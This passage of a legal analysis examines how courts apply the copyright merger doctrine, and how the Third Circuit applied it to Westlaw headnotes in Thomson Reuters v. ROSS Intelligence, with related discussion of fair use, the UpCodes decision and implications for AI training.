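In a 2005 case about a rock sculpture, the Third Circuit called merger rare and said that courts generally find it in functional works. Samuelson disputes this, because merger defenses succeeded at least partly in more than half of the opinions she studied. The cases involved works as varied as maps, banners and teaching materials. But her figure may overstate a typical defendant's chances, because she left out opinions that mentioned merger only in passing. Her study is better evidence that courts apply the doctrine to many kinds of work.

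### How broadly to define the idea

The Second Circuit's *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991) shows how much the definition of the idea can matter. George Kregos designed the nine-statistic baseball pitching form that Judge Jacobs later contrasted with West's editorial changes. The Associated Press then published a nearly identical form from another supplier. The trial judge found merger, partly because newspapers' limited space for such forms restricted the possible variations.

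Judge Jon Newman disagreed. He observed that everyone who compiles facts has the idea that their particular selection is useful. Only that selection can express that idea, so if judges defined ideas so narrowly, no compilation of facts could have copyright. He defined Kregos's idea more broadly, as a form with statistics that readers could use to predict the outcome of a game.

Judge Robert Sweet, who later sided with West in *Matthew Bender*, dissented. He thought Kregos's idea was that these nine statistics were the most significant for predicting a game. Newman conceded that if this was the idea, it had merged with its expression "by definition."

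The table compares the two judges' definitions with one that falls between them, which neither judge proposed:

| Definition of the idea | Ways to express it |
|---|---|
| Statistics can help readers compare pitchers | A great many: even with only 20 statistics to choose from, there are 167,960 possible sets of nine |
| Readers need a pitcher's season record, his record against the day's opponent and his recent results | Fewer, though a compiler could still cover five recent games instead of three, or use last season's results against the opponent |
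| These nine statistics are the best guide to the result | One: list the nine |

Each definition fairly describes what Kregos did. Counting the alternative ways to express the idea cannot show which definition a court should use, because the count depends on the definition.

Newman admitted to "some unease" about his broad definition. He imagined a doctor who publishes a list of symptoms that help diagnose a disease. If the doctor's idea is that people can recognize the disease by its symptoms, other doctors can express it with different lists. But if the idea is that these particular symptoms identify the disease, only the doctor's own list can express it. A copyright in the list might then give the doctor control of the diagnosis.

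Newman resolved this by considering what a selection is for. He saw little danger in protecting one that reflects taste or personal opinion, such as a list of socially prominent families. But protecting a selection that is the first step in an analysis, and that makes a result easier to predict, could amount to protecting the analysis. He placed Kregos's form between these extremes. Kregos believed that his statistics helped to predict games, but he left readers to decide how to weigh them and what to predict. Newman therefore used the broad definition.

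Sweet saw no difference between the pitching form and the list of symptoms, since both select the data that someone should consider when predicting a result. Samuelson also thinks Newman defined the idea too broadly. Their criticism is persuasive, because another publisher who wanted to tell readers that these nine statistics mattered most would have to list the same nine.

But Sweet's alternative has a problem too, because many compilers could lose protection under it. He distinguished the idea that a selection is useful from the idea that it is "the most useful selection possible," and most compilers choose what they think will serve their readers best.

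The broad definition allowed Kregos's claim to proceed but left him with narrow protection. Newman warned that a competitor could avoid infringement by making its own creative selection, and he doubted that the Associated Press's revised form, which kept six of the nine statistics, infringed. Kregos eventually lost the case.

The Eleventh Circuit faced a similar choice in *BUC International Corp. v. International Yacht Council*, a case about boat listings. According to the Federalist Society, the plaintiff won because the court defined the idea as presenting information about a yacht. Merger would have applied if the court had defined the idea as presenting listings organized by the yacht's rooms.

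### Opinions and explanations

Three years after *Kregos*, the Second Circuit turned Newman's remarks about taste and opinion into a more general distinction in *CCC Information Services, Inc. v. Maclean Hunter Market Reports, Inc.* (1994). Maclean Hunter published the Red Book, which estimated what most used cars up to seven years old would be worth over the next six weeks in different regions of the country. Its editors based the figures on many sources and their professional judgment. CCC copied nearly all the figures into a computer database and sold access to it. Many Red Book subscribers canceled and bought CCC's service instead.

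CCC argued that each entry expressed the editors' idea of what a car was worth, and that only a dollar figure could express it. Anyone could therefore copy any one of the figures, CCC reasoned, and so could copy them all. Judge Pierre Leval admitted that this argument was "not easily rebutted," but he thought that accepting it would remove almost all the protection Congress had given to compilations.

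Leval read *Kregos* as separating ideas that explain something or solve a problem, which he called building blocks, from ideas "infused with opinion." The public needs free access to the first kind much more than to the second kind. He put the Red Book values in the second group because they explained nothing and described no method. In the book, the publisher told subscribers to make the final judgment about a car's value themselves. Leval held that the trial court should have "withheld" the merger doctrine, partly because CCC had copied so much.

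Leval was unusually open about the role of policy in this decision. He wrote that the court in *Kregos* had avoided merger by defining the idea at a different level of abstraction from its expression. The same method works for the Red Book. If the idea is that a particular car is worth $8,000, only that figure can express it, but if the idea is to estimate what the car will sell for, other editors can publish different figures. On Leval's approach, a judge first decides whether protection would keep important ideas from the public and then defines the idea to fit, so the definition is more a statement of the result than a reason for it.

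Samuelson argues that this distinction has no basis in the copyright statute, which denies protection to "any idea," whether or not it reflects an opinion. She also doubts that judges could sort ideas consistently, since some people would consider baseball statistics building blocks of knowledge. The distinction also doesn't fit other merger cases. In 1971 the Ninth Circuit let a jeweler sell a jewel-covered bee pin much like a competitor's because any two such pins would inevitably look alike, even though the idea of a bee pin doesn't explain anything.

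She would ask instead how much practical constraints limit what an author can write. Her approach fits the statute and the case law better than Leval's distinction, but a judge who follows it still has to define the idea before deciding which constraints matter.

The Second Circuit later retreated from Leval's approach. In a 2007 case, the New York Mercantile Exchange claimed copyright in its settlement prices for commodities. Mondaq's *Commodity settlement prices subject to copyright merger doctrine* reports that the majority assumed the prices could be copyrighted but rejected the claim under the merger doctrine. The prices had to be numbers that reflected market data, so there were few ways to express them.

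### A bar to copyright or a defense to infringement

Judges also disagree about what merger does to a copyright. Some hold that it prevents copyright from arising in the merged expression. Others hold that the copyright may be valid, but that copying what the idea requires does not infringe it.

In *Kregos*, Newman preferred to treat merger as a defense, as the leading copyright treatise by Melville and David Nimmer then recommended. He thought judges could assess merger more realistically with the defendant's work in front of them. Sweet agreed that comparing the two works was useful but thought merger determined whether copyright existed. Under the statute, copyright "in no case" extends to an idea, and he read this to exclude any work that is inseparable from its idea. He also objected that Newman's approach might require a judge to find that two identical works were not "substantially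 similar," which he considered doublespeak.

According to Samuelson, William Patry rejects the merger doctrine altogether in his treatise, calling it "the doctrine that is not." Patry thinks that if an idea has only one possible expression, that expression lacks originality. His view explains cases with a single possible expression better than it explains *Morrissey*, in which the rule could be worded in several ways.

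Sweet's main practical concern was defendants who copy deliberately. If merger only explains why two works look alike, judges may reserve it for people who arrived at the same expression independently. But those people do not need merger, because independent creation is never infringement. If merger prevents copyright from arising, it also protects deliberate copiers, including a company like ROSS that no longer denies the copying. Judges can avoid Sweet's problem without treating merger as a bar to copyright if they accept that a defendant may knowingly copy any expression needed to convey the idea.

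The choice can also affect other people, because if merger leaves an entire work without copyright, its owner has no copyright to enforce against anyone. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit reached that result for a program in Lexmark's printer cartridges, because the cartridges could not work in Lexmark's printers without it. The Copyright Office can also refuse to register a work because of merger. It once refused to register Atari's paddle-and-ball video game *Breakout* on what Samuelson considers similar grounds, but an appeals court sent the decision back for reconsideration.

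A judge who treats merger as a bar cannot always decide it early. Samuelson describes a case about the mannequins that taxidermists use to mount fish. The trial judge dismissed it because of merger, but the Second Circuit sent it back because he had ruled too soon. After hearing evidence on how many ways there were to portray a fish, the trial judge again found merger.

Courts also disagree about who has to prove how many alternatives there are. Some call merger an affirmative defense, which normally means that the defendant must prove it. Samuelson reports that most put the burden on the copyright owner, because the owner must show that the defendant took original expression. The burden of proof can decide a case in which neither side has offered much evidence of other wordings.

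The difference between a bar and a defense matters less when someone copies part of a larger work, which Samuelson says is how merger most often arises. In a 2005 case, a company copied part names and numbers from a competitor's catalog. The company did not challenge the catalog's copyright, and the Sixth Circuit held that the copyright did not cover the names and numbers. In such a case, the owner keeps a valid copyright, but anyone may copy the merged part.

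*Katzman* gives some support to both approaches. Sloviter considered merger as a challenge to the validity of ETS's copyright and rejected it before she compared the two sets of questions. But she also remarked that a shortage of alternatives may affect "the extent of copying permitted", which allows a judge to consider merger when deciding infringement.

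## The Third Circuit's merger ruling and the Authors Alliance's objection

The Third Circuit held that the 2,243 headnotes were copyrightable and rejected ROSS's argument that merger left them unprotected. Dave Hansen disagreed in an October 2, 2026, post for the Authors Alliance, writing in the title that the court "gets merger wrong." In the caption to the post's illustration, the group wrote that it hopes the series will end with "only three judges getting merger doctrine spectacularly wrong."

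In the title, Hansen also complains that the court did fair use a disservice. This complaint is independent of the one about merger. Fair use excuses copying from material that copyright protects, so if merger applied to all 2,243 headnotes, ROSS would win on them without a fair use defense. If merger applied to none, the court could still have been right or wrong about fair use.

### Facts in the opinion that bear on merger

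Headnotes can survive a merger defense only if others can state the same points of law in enough different ways. Montgomery-Reeves records several facts that help Thomson Reuters show this, though each has limits.

One is West's definition of a headnote, which lets an editor state either the law "in the abstract" or the result it compels on the facts. An editor working on *Feist* could therefore accurately define originality or write that a telephone company's alphabetical listings were not original. Those two sentences are alternative wordings of one idea only if the idea is what *Feist* decided about originality. If the idea is the definition of originality, the sentence about telephone listings expresses a different idea.

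Ritti and Whitford reported that Montgomery-Reeves raised the condensed headnotes at the hearing. The amount of text an editor condensed matters for merger as well as for originality, because someone who turns three paragraphs into a sentence has many more ways to write it accurately than someone who trims a single short sentence.

Her footnote about ROSS's expert also helps, because it indicates that these headnotes are worded differently from the opinions. Each of the 2,243 points of law therefore has at least two wordings, the judge's and the editor's, so merger cannot apply on the theory that only one wording exists. In *Morrissey*, however, the First Circuit found merger in a contest rule that had several possible wordings.

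The footnote mainly concerns copying, which is a separate question from merger. Bibas had written in the District of Delaware that the dispute "boils down to" whether LegalEase took its questions from the headnotes or from the opinions. But even if LegalEase is proved to have copied a headnote, merger would allow the copying if nobody could reasonably state the point in a different way.

Third Circuit precedent also favored Thomson Reuters. Montgomery-Reeves begins her opinion by quoting *Whelan Associates v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory* (1986), a case about software for running a dental laboratory, to show that old copyright principles apply to new technology. In *Whelan*, the Third Circuit also defined the idea of a useful work very broadly, as the work's purpose, and treated everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. If the purpose of a headnote is to tell lawyers which point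 of law an opinion contains, many different sentences could serve it, so the wording of a particular headnote would count as expression.

The Second Circuit criticized that definition in 1992, objecting that the *Whelan* court had assumed a program contains only one idea, when it may contain many. The same objection applies to headnotes, because a headnote has a general purpose but also states a particular rule. Being able to write a headnote about something else does not help lawyers who want to state that rule.

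More recently, the Third Circuit considered merger in *Silvertop Associates v. Kangaroo Manufacturing*, a dispute over a full-body banana costume. According to Justia's *Copyright Opinion Summaries*, the court held that the doctrine did not apply because there were many other ways to make a costume look like a banana, so a copyright in one costume would not effectively monopolize the idea. Bibas used similar reasoning when he wrote that there are many ways to express points of law.

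A costume maker has more freedom than a headnote editor, though. A banana costume can be longer, wider or a different yellow and still be a banana costume. But a headnote that says a landlord "should have known" about a danger, when the court said he "knew," states a different rule. *Silvertop* supports asking how many alternatives there are, but we can infer little about headnotes from the answer for costumes.

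### The Alliance's argument against counting every wording

The Authors Alliance had already objected in February 2025 that Bibas counted every possible wording instead of only the reasonable and natural ones. It described merger as a safeguard for people who want to refer to facts. There is nearly always another way to word a fact, so merger would almost never apply if every possible wording counted.

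This is a good objection to Bibas's reasoning. The law firm Paul, Weiss illustrates merger by contrasting a play about a murder, which writers can express in thousands of ways, with the equation e=mc2, which they can express "practically in one way." The word "practically" matters because a physicist could also write that the energy in a body equals its mass multiplied twice by the speed of light. That sentence is accurate, but no judge would cite it as a reason to give someone control of the equation.

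The Alliance's account is weaker in two places. First, it treated merger as a reason for calling an expression unoriginal. This doesn't change the result if merger applies, but it can lead a court to think that finding a creative spark also resolves the merger question. Second, it described headnotes as verbatim copying with some basic paraphrasing of facts, which does not fit the 2,243 headnotes on appeal.

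Even if the Alliance is right that courts should count only natural wordings, ROSS wins only if a headnote has few of them, and the Alliance's principle doesn't establish that.

### Accuracy and the room to vary

Two briefs supporting ROSS tried to show that there are few ways to write a headnote. Meeker argued that a headnote has to track the court's words to be accurate, so a better headnote leaves its editor less room to vary the wording. She criticized Bibas for rejecting merger without considering this. Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms went further, arguing that merger bars copyright in individual headnotes altogether.

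Meeker's argument is strong when a rule contains terms with settled legal meanings. Suppose a court holds that a party must prove fraud by "clear and convincing evidence," which is a particular standard of proof. If an editor changed this to "strong and persuasive evidence," readers would wonder whether the court had created a new standard, so every good headnote on that holding will use the court's exact phrase.

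But editors can phrase the rest of the sentence around those four words in different ways. One could write, "A plaintiff must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence." Another could write, "Fraud requires clear and convincing evidence, and a mere preponderance is not enough." Accuracy dictates only some of the words in a headnote, so the argument works best for short headnotes made up mostly of those words.

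Meeker's argument also gets some support from West's instruction to follow the court's language, but the instruction is weak evidence of merger because West chose it. Another publisher could tell its editors to put every holding into plain English, and the results might be less precise in some cases and easier to understand in others. In *Apple v. Franklin*, the Third Circuit refused to let Franklin's commercial goal of compatibility reduce the number of alternative expressions. A publisher's house style should not reduce it either. The reason behind West's instruction can, however, because some changes of wording would misstate the law.

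The platforms' claim about all individual headnotes is too broad. It may be right about a headnote that states a familiar rule in ten words, but is much less convincing for one that condenses a page of discussion into 800 characters.

ROSS's side could make better use of a difference between this case and *Katzman*. Princeton Review could test the same punctuation rule with a question that meant something different, but a legal publisher writing a rival headnote has to report the same holding and can vary only the wording and the detail.

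### Lexis, its owner and the newcomers

Thomson Reuters replied that editors can and do word the same point differently, and it offered Lexis's headnotes as proof. This is better evidence than Bibas's general statement about language, because Lexis sells its headnotes to lawyers who depend on them, which shows that its wordings are practical. They therefore count as alternatives even under the Alliance's test, provided that the two publishers were stating the same point.

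RELX, which owns Lexis, also supported Thomson Reuters. It filed a brief on November 26, 2025, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page tracking the lawsuit on ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lexis is West's largest competitor and would have been among the first to suffer if West's copyrights had left other publishers without usable words. RELX's support for Thomson Reuters suggests that at least two publishers can coexist.

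However, RELX has its own headnotes to protect, so it benefits from copyright in headnotes as much as West does. The merger doctrine exists largely to protect later entrants, who can take little comfort from the fact that the first two publishers have not interfered with each other. The newer research platforms, which would have to write headnotes after both West and Lexis, supported ROSS.

The Copyright Alliance (2025) also filed a brief for Thomson Reuters. The group explains merger using a recipe's list of ingredients, where a cook has almost no choice about how to write "two eggs." An editor usually has some choice about how to write a sentence about a holding, so the group could consistently accept the doctrine and still oppose ROSS.

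### Alternative headnotes for *Feist*

Bibas's imitation headnote makes it possible to test these claims on a text that anyone can read. O'Connor's definition has two conditions, independent creation and at least some minimal degree of creativity. Here are five other attempts at a headnote on that definition, with bold type for the words that an accurate version needs in some form:

| Possible headnote | Does it state the same law? |
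|---|---|
| A work is **original** in **copyright** law if its author created it independently and with at least minimal **creativity**. | Yes |
| For **copyright**, an **original** work is one that shows slight **creativity** and that its author did not copy. | Yes |
| The **originality** that **copyright** requires has two parts: the author must not have copied the work, and it must be at least a little **creative**. | Yes |
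| A work that its author copied, or that has no creativity, is not original for copyright purposes. | No. It gives two ways to fail but does not say that a work avoiding both is original. |
| Copyright treats a work as original only if it is new and creative. | No. It adds a requirement of novelty and leaves out how little creativity is enough. |

"Original" has to stay because "new" would change the rule, which requires only independent creation. "Artistic" cannot replace "creative" because a plain business letter may qualify. The word "copyright" shows where the definition applies.

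The remaining parts of the rule must also stay, but their wording can change. "Created it independently" means the same as "did not copy it." An editor can call the threshold "minimal" or "slight," but dropping the qualifier would make the test sound harder to meet than it is. O'Connor described the threshold both as "some minimal degree" of creativity and as "extremely low."

A critic could answer that "minimal degree of creativity" is now a legal term that lawyers search for and later judges repeat. An editor who writes "slight creativity" states the rule correctly but makes the headnote harder to find and less safe to quote. On this view, the second and third headnotes in the table are possible but unnatural, and a court should ignore them.

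A small calculation shows how much depends on that objection. Suppose an editor has these choices:

- three openings: "a work is original in copyright if," "copyright treats a work as original when" or "originality in copyright means that"
- two ways to describe the first condition, as independent creation or as not copying
- two ways to describe the second, as minimal creativity or as slight creativity
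- either order for the two conditions

The editor can also add points that O'Connor makes elsewhere in the opinion: that the threshold is very low, that an original work need not be new, that labor alone is not enough, and that the telephone listings failed. The editor can include any, all or none of these four points, which gives sixteen possible combinations.

| Definition of the idea | Choices left to the editor | Possible headnotes |
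|---|---|---|
| The two-part test in O'Connor's own legal terms | Opening and order: 3 × 2 | 6 |
| The two-part test in any accurate words | Opening, both descriptions and order: 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 24 |
| What *Feist* says about originality | All of the above, with any of the optional points: 24 × 16 | 384 |

The lists are short, and an inventive editor could lengthen them. But the totals differ by a factor of 64 solely because the definition of the idea changes, while the opinion, the editor and the basic vocabulary stay the same.

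### Why 24 wordings may be too few

The middle figure is hard to accept because of how far each copyright extends. Many of the 24 headnotes differ by only a word or two, so the owner of one could also claim that the most similar ones infringe it.

Suppose the order of the conditions makes no legal difference, which leaves twelve wordings. Suppose also that a copyright in one wording covers any other that changes only the opening, only the first description or only the second. Each copyright then covers five of the twelve: the headnote itself, two with other openings, and two with one description changed. Two owners could cover at most ten wordings, but three could cover all twelve. For example, the first and third could use different openings with "independent creation" and "minimal creativity," and the second could use the remaining opening with "not copying" and "slight creativity."

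That is close to the situation the First Circuit feared in *Morrissey*. After West, Lexis and a third publisher had written their headnotes, a fourth would have no wording left from the list. If each of the three places had four options instead of two or three, there would be 64 wordings, and it would take eight owners to cover them. A modest increase in real alternatives therefore makes the problem much less serious.

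Real courts measure similarity less mechanically. A fourth publisher whose editor wrote the same headnote independently would also not infringe. But an editor who regularly uses Westlaw might have trouble proving independence, and publishers may avoid a natural wording for fear of being sued.

### The sentence that is already free

The fourth publisher can also use O'Connor's own sentence, which is in the public domain. If her words are the best way to state the rule, as Meeker's argument suggests, anyone can use them as a headnote without copying West.

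This considerably weakens the case for merger in the *Feist* example. Fourteen of the eighteen words in Bibas's headnote come from O'Connor, in the same order. The editor supplied only "originality" in place of "original," the words "for" and "purposes," and "has" in place of "possesses." A rival could easily avoid these changes by writing "in copyright law" or keeping O'Connor's opening, so no one needs the editor's words to express the idea.

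The same comparison is also a problem for Thomson Reuters, because four small changes are weak evidence of creativity. When a headnote closely follows a judge's clear sentence, the words that are hard to replace are the judge's. The editor's own words are easy to replace, so merger adds little, but they are hardly creative, so originality is the better objection.

Headnotes that condense a long passage pose the opposite problem for ROSS. The opinion may contain no single sentence that a rival could borrow, but the editor had to choose what to keep and how to connect it, and other editors could choose differently. The more choices the editor had to make, the harder it is to say that only a few sentences were possible.

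Merger is most plausible between these two types, when a judge's sentence needs a small repair before it makes sense alone. Suppose a judge wrote that the tenant "cannot recover from him, because he had no notice of it." Nobody can use that as a headnote. Several careful editors might well write the same replacement, "A tenant cannot recover from a landlord who had no notice of the ice," because there are few natural ways to fill the gaps while staying close to the judge's wording.

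An editor could still avoid the problem by writing about dangerous conditions in general, or by mentioning the steps and the darkness. Those headnotes are true alternatives if the idea is defined as the landlord's duty to his tenants, but not if it is defined as the result on these facts.

### Did ROSS need West's words?

A judge could also use the three texts in Bibas's example to consider merger from the defendant's side. ROSS wanted questions that lawyers might ask, and its memo question for *Feist* would have begun, "Does originality for copyright purposes mean." LegalEase could have asked instead, "What makes a work original enough for copyright?" or "How creative does a work have to be before copyright protects it?" Either question would have led to the same passage in the opinion.

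A judge who treats merger as a defense to infringement would probably find this persuasive. A lawyer's question can be even less precise than a headnote because it does not have to state the rule. LegalEase used the headnotes because they were "an easy way" to frame questions, and convenience is not the kind of necessity the merger cases describe.

If merger is a limit on copyright itself, West has no copyright in a headnote that is one of only a few natural ways to state a rule, and LegalEase could copy it whether or not ROSS needed it to. ROSS Intelligence raised merger as one of its reasons for denying that headnotes are original, which fits this second approach better. The example of the question therefore rebuts ROSS's argument only if merger is a defense.

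### The disagreement about the idea

Both sides could accept every figure in the table for *Feist* and still disagree about merger. Thomson Reuters needs the idea to be a point of law that editors may state in any accurate words, or with different facts, while ROSS's supporters need it to be the holding in the terms that lawyers would naturally use. A list of alternative headnotes can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about which headnotes express the same idea.

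The Second Circuit recently dealt with a similar choice in a lawsuit over diamond prices. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rapaport v. Nivoda* explains that the trial court dismissed the case because it thought the market price of diamonds with particular characteristics could be expressed in only one way, by the listed numbers. The Second Circuit held that this was wrong. Its decision does not bind the Third Circuit, but it shows the risk of defining the idea very narrowly, even when the expression is only a number.

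Diamond prices are not a close match for headnotes, because a competing price guide can publish a different estimate of what a diamond is worth, while a competing legal publisher cannot reach its own view of what the court held. That makes a narrow definition more reasonable for headnotes than for price lists.

The middle definition in the table is probably the best of the three. The broadest one counts headnotes that say something else, which don't help a person who wants to state this rule. The narrowest one treats every phrase in an opinion as part of the law, although judges often choose their words for style and describe the same test differently later in the same opinion. Under the middle definition, terms such as "clear and convincing evidence" are part of the idea because changing them changes the rule, and the rest of the sentence is expression.

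A court using that definition would have to consider headnotes individually or at least in groups. A merger defense would rarely succeed against a headnote that condenses several paragraphs, but it might succeed against some short ones, especially those that only fix the wording of a judge's sentence. Bibas is right that there are generally "many ways" to express a point of law, but he hasn't shown that this is true of each of the 2,243 points. The Alliance is right to reject his statement as a sufficient answer, though that doesn't establish that any large share of the headnotes had merged.

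### Whether thin copyright would be enough

Thin copyright, which only near-identical copying infringes, is a compromise. In the calculation for *Feist*, each owner would control one of the twelve wordings instead of five, so it would take twelve owners instead of three to use up the list. A fourth publisher could avoid infringement by changing the opening or one of the descriptions.

This would address much of the concern about newcomers. It is consistent with Sloviter's remarks in *Katzman* and with Bibas's demand for a closer match when a headnote has less protectable expression.

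A narrow copyright would not satisfy someone who accepts the Alliance's argument in full. If a rule has only two or three natural wordings, even a narrow copyright in one of them takes away a good part of what everyone else needs. Publishers would have to search existing headnotes before stating the rule, then choose a slightly worse sentence to be safe. The First Circuit avoided that outcome in *Morrissey* by denying protection altogether.

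ROSS would gain little from thin copyright either, because unlike merger, it would not excuse near-verbatim copying. LegalEase's sample question about abandoned property in Nevada, for example, kept nearly all of the headnote's words. Bibas found infringement only where a question very closely tracked a headnote, so the copying of many of the 2,243 headnotes would probably still infringe under a test of near-identity. ROSS could argue that turning a statement into a question makes the texts different enough, but that change is mechanical and leaves most of the wording intact.

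Goldman argued in 2025 that the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, was "critical" in this case because it gives people room to copy fact-like material that somehow qualifies for copyright. His approach would let West keep its copyright while making it easier to excuse a particular use. It offers publishers less certainty before they copy than merger does, because a judge weighs that factor together with three others.

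## What the ruling binds and what it leaves undecided

The Third Circuit affirmed only partial summary judgment, and only for 2,243 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Bibas had picked those because their wording closely matched ROSS's memo questions but not the opinions. The rest of the lawsuit belongs to the trial court in Delaware, which still has to settle several matters:

- whether some of the 2,243 copyrights had expired, or Thomson Reuters had registered them too late
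- whether ROSS infringed any of the other 19,544 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused it of copying
- whether and how ROSS used the Key Number System
- how much ROSS owes

Thomson Reuters also sued for tortious interference with contract, which means wrongly causing someone else to break an agreement. The appeal did not concern that claim.

For the 19,544 other headnotes, Bibas's 2025 view that even word-for-word copies are original still applies in his court, because the Third Circuit reportedly neither approved nor rejected it. But a trial judge can revise such a ruling until the case ends, as Bibas did with his 2023 decision. ROSS could ask him to change his mind again about headnotes that closely follow an opinion, and it could now point out that the Third Circuit did not need so broad a view to reach its decision.

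### Other courts and other headnotes

The opinion is binding precedent for federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and for later three-judge panels of the Third Circuit. Judges elsewhere in the country may follow it if they find it persuasive.

Judges bound by the decision must still apply it to the headnotes in front of them. Montgomery-Reeves based her conclusion on "undisputed evidence" about Thomson Reuters' materials, which another defendant might dispute. If that defendant showed, for example, that a headnote differed from the opinion only in a pronoun and a verb tense, a judge could find the headnote unoriginal without contradicting the Third Circuit.

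The court also did not decide whether the Key Number System is original, because ROSS did not contest this in its briefs. An appeals court normally considers only the arguments that the losing side makes in its briefs, and a party forfeits any argument it leaves out.

ROSS therefore remains subject to Bibas's finding that the system is original, but other companies are not, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges or defendants outside the case. A future challenger could use *Southco* against the numbers, since an editor who knows West's index may have little choice about which number fits a headnote. West would have a stronger claim to the index, because it had to decide how to divide American law into topics. Judge Becker thought similar decisions justified protecting the catalog of dental procedures.

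### Fair use and slight creativity

Courts decide whether copying is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Montgomery-Reeves held that ROSS's copying was not fair, because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose." ROSS had run advertisements comparing its platform and prices with Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched to ROSS. Thomson Reuters had also used the headnotes to train its own AI search feature, WestSearch Plus. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judges considered ROSS's use only minimally transformative, meaning it did little that the headnotes did not already do.

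Originality also matters under the second fair use factor. Courts allow more copying of texts with little creativity, so evidence too weak to defeat a copyright can still help the copier. West's instruction to follow the court's language did not persuade the judges that the headnotes were unoriginal, but it does suggest that they are more factual than most writing. According to Brinsa, this factor slightly favored ROSS.

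The second factor was not enough to establish fair use, because the court had to weigh all four factors together. The main problem with ROSS's defense was that ROSS had used the headnotes to build a competing substitute, and a text's lack of creativity has no bearing on that. In 2025, Goldman had called the second factor "critical" to the case, but it did not change the result.

The second factor might help ROSS more with the headnotes still awaiting trial. Bibas's selection favored headnotes that differed from their opinions, so many of the remaining ones are probably less creative. But ROSS used them for the same purpose and in the same market. ROSS would do better to argue that headnotes that barely change a judge's sentence are unoriginal than to argue that copying them was fair.

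### What the ruling means for generative AI

Montgomery-Reeves writes that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI," meaning it created no new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court "went out of its way" to make this distinction, but that copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending AI lawsuits.

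The Copyright Alliance, which had supported Thomson Reuters, stated its view in the title of a post by Kevin Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. That view has some basis, because ROSS lost even though its engine never showed users a headnote. A company whose model writes articles or songs that compete with the ones in its training data could be in a worse position.

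ROSS and Westlaw both helped lawyers find passages in court opinions. But most people who use a general chatbot aren't trying to replace any particular book in its training data, so its developer can argue that its purpose in using the book is much less similar to the author's. The ruling poses the greatest risk to AI companies that train on a competitor's material to sell the same kind of product. According to Practice Source, Thomson Reuters itself told the Third Circuit that this dispute differed from others about AI training.

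In the other lawsuits, the originality ruling will probably matter less than the fair use ruling. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists Disney, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Association of American Publishers among those that filed briefs for Thomson Reuters. Nobody seriously doubts that films, songs and novels are original. The originality ruling is more useful to companies that own short, factual texts, such as abstracts of scientific papers or notes on statutes, because an AI developer might otherwise argue that copyright doesn't protect them.

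### Building standards that became law

On April 7, 2026, less than six months before it ruled against ROSS, the Third Circuit sided with a company that had copied legal material. Its decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* let the company's website keep privately written building standards online while a lawsuit continued. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) describes the opinion as precedential, so the judges in ROSS's case had to take it into account. LawNext's *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards* (2026) reports that Judge Restrepo, who also sat on the ROSS panel, wrote the opinion. On April 27, the court ordered both sides in ROSS's case to explain in no more than seven pages what impact, if any, *UpCodes* had on the appeal, and they filed their briefs on May 11.

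The U.S. Copyright Office summarizes the case in *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). Legislatures often make an ASTM technical standard part of the law by naming it, without reprinting the text. UpCodes, a for-profit startup, posted ten ASTM standards that were part of the 2018 International Building Code, which Philadelphia and other places had adopted as law. ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes stop before trial. The trial judge refused because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use, and the Third Circuit agreed.

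Three of the four factors favored UpCodes. ASTM publishes standards to recommend good practice, while UpCodes posted them to tell people what the law required. The court considered these different purposes even though the text was identical. The standards were factual, and their adoption as law made them even less like the kind of work that copyright mainly protects. UpCodes had copied them in full, but people may need to read an entire standard to comply with it. The court could not tell how much UpCodes had hurt ASTM's sales, because ASTM had since updated nine of the ten standards and UpCodes still displayed the old versions.

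Headnotes differ from those standards in several ways:

| | Standards in *UpCodes* | Headnotes in *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding once a government adopts them | None |
| Another source for the same law | Often none, because the law may only name the standard | The court opinion |
| Reason for copying | To show the public what the law requires | To write training questions for a search engine |
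| Copier's product | Free access to older standards while ASTM sold newer ones | A commercial service meant to replace Westlaw |
| Stage of the case | Before trial, on a request for an injunction | Summary judgment |

The most important difference between the two cases is that UpCodes needed the text it copied and ROSS did not. A builder in Philadelphia who has to follow a standard cannot rely on someone else's paraphrase of it. The court said UpCodes could not spread the law "without copying the law itself." Lawyers, by contrast, can find the law in the opinion without reading the headnote, and ROSS already had about ten million opinions. That also weakens ROSS's complaint that West had put publicly owned sentences behind a paywall.

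ROSS could reasonably cite *UpCodes* to show that a company may copy entire works and earn money from a related service without losing a fair use defense. The decision was much less useful on originality, because the Third Circuit decided only that UpCodes was likely to show fair use, and a court can find fair use even when the copyright is valid.

The Copyright Alliance argued in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that the judges had confused UpCodes' stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. That confusion would be a serious problem if it let any company with a worthy mission copy what it liked. But ROSS could also have said that it wanted to make the law easier to find, and it lost. The two decisions are consistent if a copier needs a good reason to use the particular text it took.

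Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought that *UpCodes* might offer AI companies a way to win but could be hard to apply to AI. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* was more doubtful and called the decision "not a green light for AI training." ROSS's defeat supports the law firm's caution, at least for a company that trains on a direct competitor's work.

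### What a rival may still do

A rival publisher can still sell the opinions with headnotes of its own, including any that match West's by coincidence.

A company that wants to train a search engine can have lawyers write its questions directly from the opinions. According to Stevens & Lee, Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have built its product from opinions alone. The main obstacle is cost. By ROSS's figures, its memos cost about $40 per question when the lawyers had headnotes to work from. Lawyers who had to find each point of law themselves would presumably have charged more.

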